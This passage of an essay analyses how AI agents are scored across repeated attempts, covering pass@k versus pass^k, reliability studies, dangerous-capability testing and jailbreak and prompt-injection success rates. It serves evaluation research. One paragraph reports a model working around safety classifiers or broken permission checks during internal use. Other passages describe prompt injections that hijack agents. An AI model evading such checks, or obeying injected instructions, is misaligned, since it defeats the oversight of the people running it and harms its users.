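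Better checking could not undo an email that the agent had already sent, and good checking is also hard to get. Barres and colleagues asked five models to read finished runs, without the list of requirements, and say whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five rejected only 22% to 38% of the runs that the judge had marked as failures. All 30 readings of the two bad days in the advertiser task were favourable. A manager who let one of these models choose among three runs would often get a bad one, so 84.0% overstates what retries would achieve in practice.

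The scores could be too high or too low. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once, which removed the easiest ones. But in a review of 150 runs, their judge erred toward leniency, passing eight that human reviewers failed. Office workers are not perfectly reliable either. People who did the same simulated days without an AI assistant fully passed 6.2% of them, though they were new to the company and the clock ran at eight times normal speed.

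Other tests show that the gap between best-of-k and all-of-k scores depends on the agent and the task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 19.3% of single repeats and 13.8% of five-run sequences, far more than the 0.03% expected if runs were independent (0.193^5). Of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed 12 every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on tasks labelled "stop", so its three attempts at any such task all succeeded or all failed. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and their failures recurred across attempts, so retrying does little to help.

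### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Agents' average success has risen faster than their consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA (165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files) and a subset of τ-bench's airline tasks without known grading errors. Their overall reliability score combines consistency across runs, robustness to faults and reworded instructions, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts success.

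Accuracy climbed over those two years, while the reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents became better at judging how often they succeed, and newer models broke fewer rules, but consistency, another part of reliability, changed little. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same project, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model.

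How strong a conclusion this supports depends on the measure of consistency. For a task with success rate p, Rabanser and colleagues use

$$C = (2p-1)^2$$

and average it over tasks. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. They chose it to keep reliability separate from capability, and it does so rather thoroughly. An agent whose success rate on a task rises from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps a consistency of 0.16, even though its pass^8 grows from less than 0.0001 to 0.058. Flat consistency therefore doesn't mean that dependable results have become no more common. Pass^k on a fixed set of tasks goes up whenever the success rates do, so it has very probably improved as well.

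Rabanser and colleagues also find that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models can attempt a task in more ways and so vary more. The same formula could also account for some of the pattern, because it counts a small model that fails a task every time as perfectly consistent.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a customer service test in Southeast Asian languages, uses a different measure, pass^3 divided by pass@1. On a single task with success rate p, this ratio is p², which is 0.81 when p is 0.9 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. A more capable agent will therefore usually look more robust. Reporting both pass@1 and pass^k is simpler and loses less information.

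Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, with three attempts per task and scaffold. Average single-attempt success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 50.5% on tasks of half an hour to two hours, and was 52.1% on longer tasks. These figures are pass@1, although the paper defines its "reliability decay curve" in terms of pass^k, so they show that longer tasks are harder but give little evidence about repeatability. The decline also varied greatly by kind of work. Partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

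Khanal and colleagues found that results for the strongest models varied about two and a half times as much on longer tasks as on shorter ones, and they treat this as a mark of capability. That interpretation looks weaker when the models' success rates are considered. The variance of a pass-or-fail score is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it grows as p falls from near 1 toward one half. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on shorter tasks to 83.2% on longer ones, which alone would multiply the variance by 2.4. The measured ratio was 2.6.

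They also report "meltdowns" in up to 19% of DeepSeek V3's attempts at the longest tasks. Their detector flags a disorderly mix of tools within a window of five steps, and its threshold is low enough that four different tools in five calls would exceed it. Competent work can also involve such a mix, and DeepSeek V3 had one of the highest partial-credit scores on those tasks.

Inconsistency matters more when no one reviews an agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, yet unacceptable as an agent that acts alone.

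### Why tests for dangerous abilities should be optimistic

A test for a dangerous ability needs to show whether someone who wants to do harm could get the model to succeed. If testers overrate the model, its developer adds unnecessary safeguards or delays a release, but if they miss an ability, people may misuse it before anyone has prepared. Someone misusing the model can also retry, so a low success rate is only weak evidence of safety.

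Thresholds for such abilities often concern whether a model can do something at all. OpenAI places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria, one of which is being able to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". This criterion sets no minimum success rate, so a model that succeeds in one run out of a hundred arguably meets it, even though its pass@1 would be only about 1%.

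Even pass@k can underestimate the risk of misuse if the misuser makes more attempts than the tester. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack 1% of the time. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no successes, but a misuser who makes 300 has a 95% chance of at least one. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, even 100 failures in 100 attempts rule out only success rates above about 3%. At a 3% success rate, a misuser who makes 100 attempts would still have a 95% chance of at least one success.

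The k in a best-of-k test should reflect how many attempts a misuser could really make and check, which limits how optimistic the test should be. Repeated attempts only help a misuser who can recognise success and keep trying after a failure. A computer attack either gets in or doesn't, so success is easy to recognise, but failed attacks on a live network may alert its owner. Someone following faulty instructions for a biological experiment may never learn which step was wrong. This argument is based on how misuse would work, since the test results don't measure how many attempts misusers actually make.

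Testers can also be optimistic in choosing which configuration to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, when it wants to measure the model's underlying ability. A pass@k score for the public version, Fable 5.1, would reflect both the model's ability and what its safeguards block.

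### Counting harms

The formula 1 − (1 − h)^k also gives the chance of at least one harmful act in k attempts, where h is the chance in a single attempt. Measuring the chance of at least one occurrence is optimistic for successes but pessimistic for harms. The corresponding measure of safety is the chance that all k attempts are harmless.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this stricter measure for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In tests with attackers who adapt over several turns, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. OpenAI reports results for different values of n.

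The same document reports an average for prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to take over the agent. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of working, the probability of at least one success would be 0.19 over 100 attacks and 0.88 over 1,000. The true probabilities could be much lower if most of the successes come from a few weaknesses.

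Results for an earlier model show how large that correction can be. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. Some situations must have been far easier to attack than others, or repeated attacks must have resembled each other. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%, and in a restricted coding setting it was 0%. Testers couldn't have predicted these numbers from a single-attempt rate, so they have to measure repeated attacks directly.

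Rare behaviors also occur regularly when an agent is used at large scale. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and detected it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, 10,000 completions would include at least one case with probability 0.63, and a million would include about a hundred.

Published tests of dangerous abilities mix the rules. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of hacking ability, gives an average for one set of challenges and a count of those solved at least once for another. Anthropic's results on *Cybench*, a set of hacking puzzles, are averages over 10 to 30 trials per puzzle. The UK AI Security Institute's results are also averages, as ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) relays them.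 The figures side by side:

| Source | Event | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra solves a challenge in the Atomic suite | At least once | 20 of 22 |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra succeeds on CyScenarioBench | Average | 59% |
| *Cybench* | Claude Opus 4.6 solves a puzzle | Average | 100% |
| ProPakistani | GPT-5.5 solves an expert task | Average | 71.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra resists an injection | Average | 99.79% |
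| VentureBeat | An injection defeats Claude Opus 4.6 | At least once in 200 | 78.6% |

The scores of 20 out of 22 and 59% can't be compared, because they come from different challenges and different scoring rules. The scoring rule no longer matters on *Cybench*, because once a model solves every puzzle on every attempt, pass@k, pass@1 and pass^k are all 1. Testers then need harder puzzles to learn anything more.

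### Selecting agents by their test scores

Developers also use test scores to choose among models, prompts and scaffolds. Choosing the design with the highest pass@k is a coarse form of training on pass@k, and it shapes everything that affects the score, including the temperature and the number of retries. Over many tasks, it favours designs whose attempts differ from one another.

The choice of k can greatly change the gap between two agents, as it does in the attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, Devstral-2 at temperature 0 solved 35.4% of tasks on a single attempt and DeepSWE-Preview at its usual temperature solved 34.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. With five attempts, Devstral-2 reached about 60% and DeepSWE-Preview 52.9%. A developer would therefore clearly favour Devstral-2 when selecting by pass@5, but would have almost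 no basis for choosing by pass@1.

Those results are measured, but we are inferring that repeated selection of this kind would produce ever more variable agents, and further that the extra variation would include harmful acts. Given how the score is calculated, the first inference is likely to hold when tasks differ and the score doesn't penalize failures. The second depends on whether riskier attempts also succeed more often on hard tasks. To find out, a developer could select from the same pool of agent designs for several rounds by pass@1, pass@8 and pass^8, then compare how often the agents selected by each score cause harm in a single attempt.

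Selection can favour agents that retry even when the official measure is pass@1. If an agent succeeds on each try with probability 0.3, checks its own work perfectly and tries up to five times, the benchmark records one attempt with a success rate of 0.83. This design is sensible in a sandbox, but on a live system every try has real effects. A benchmark that reports neither the number of actions nor their consequences gives the developer no reason to limit them.

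Choosing the agent with the highest score also rewards luck. Single-run scores in the software experiment typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With that much variation, if ten equally good agents each take the test once, the winner's score will exceed its true success rate by about 2.3 points on average. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports this effect on individual tasks, where repeats tended to score lower if the benchmark had recorded a success and higher if it had recorded a failure.

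More runs reduce the problem but make testing more expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Their attempts averaged about 430,000 tokens each, so nine runs over 500 tasks would take about 1.9 billion tokens per agent. Smaller open-weight models on simpler tasks are much cheaper to test. Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per attempt and estimate that all 23,392 attempts cost between $80 and $120.
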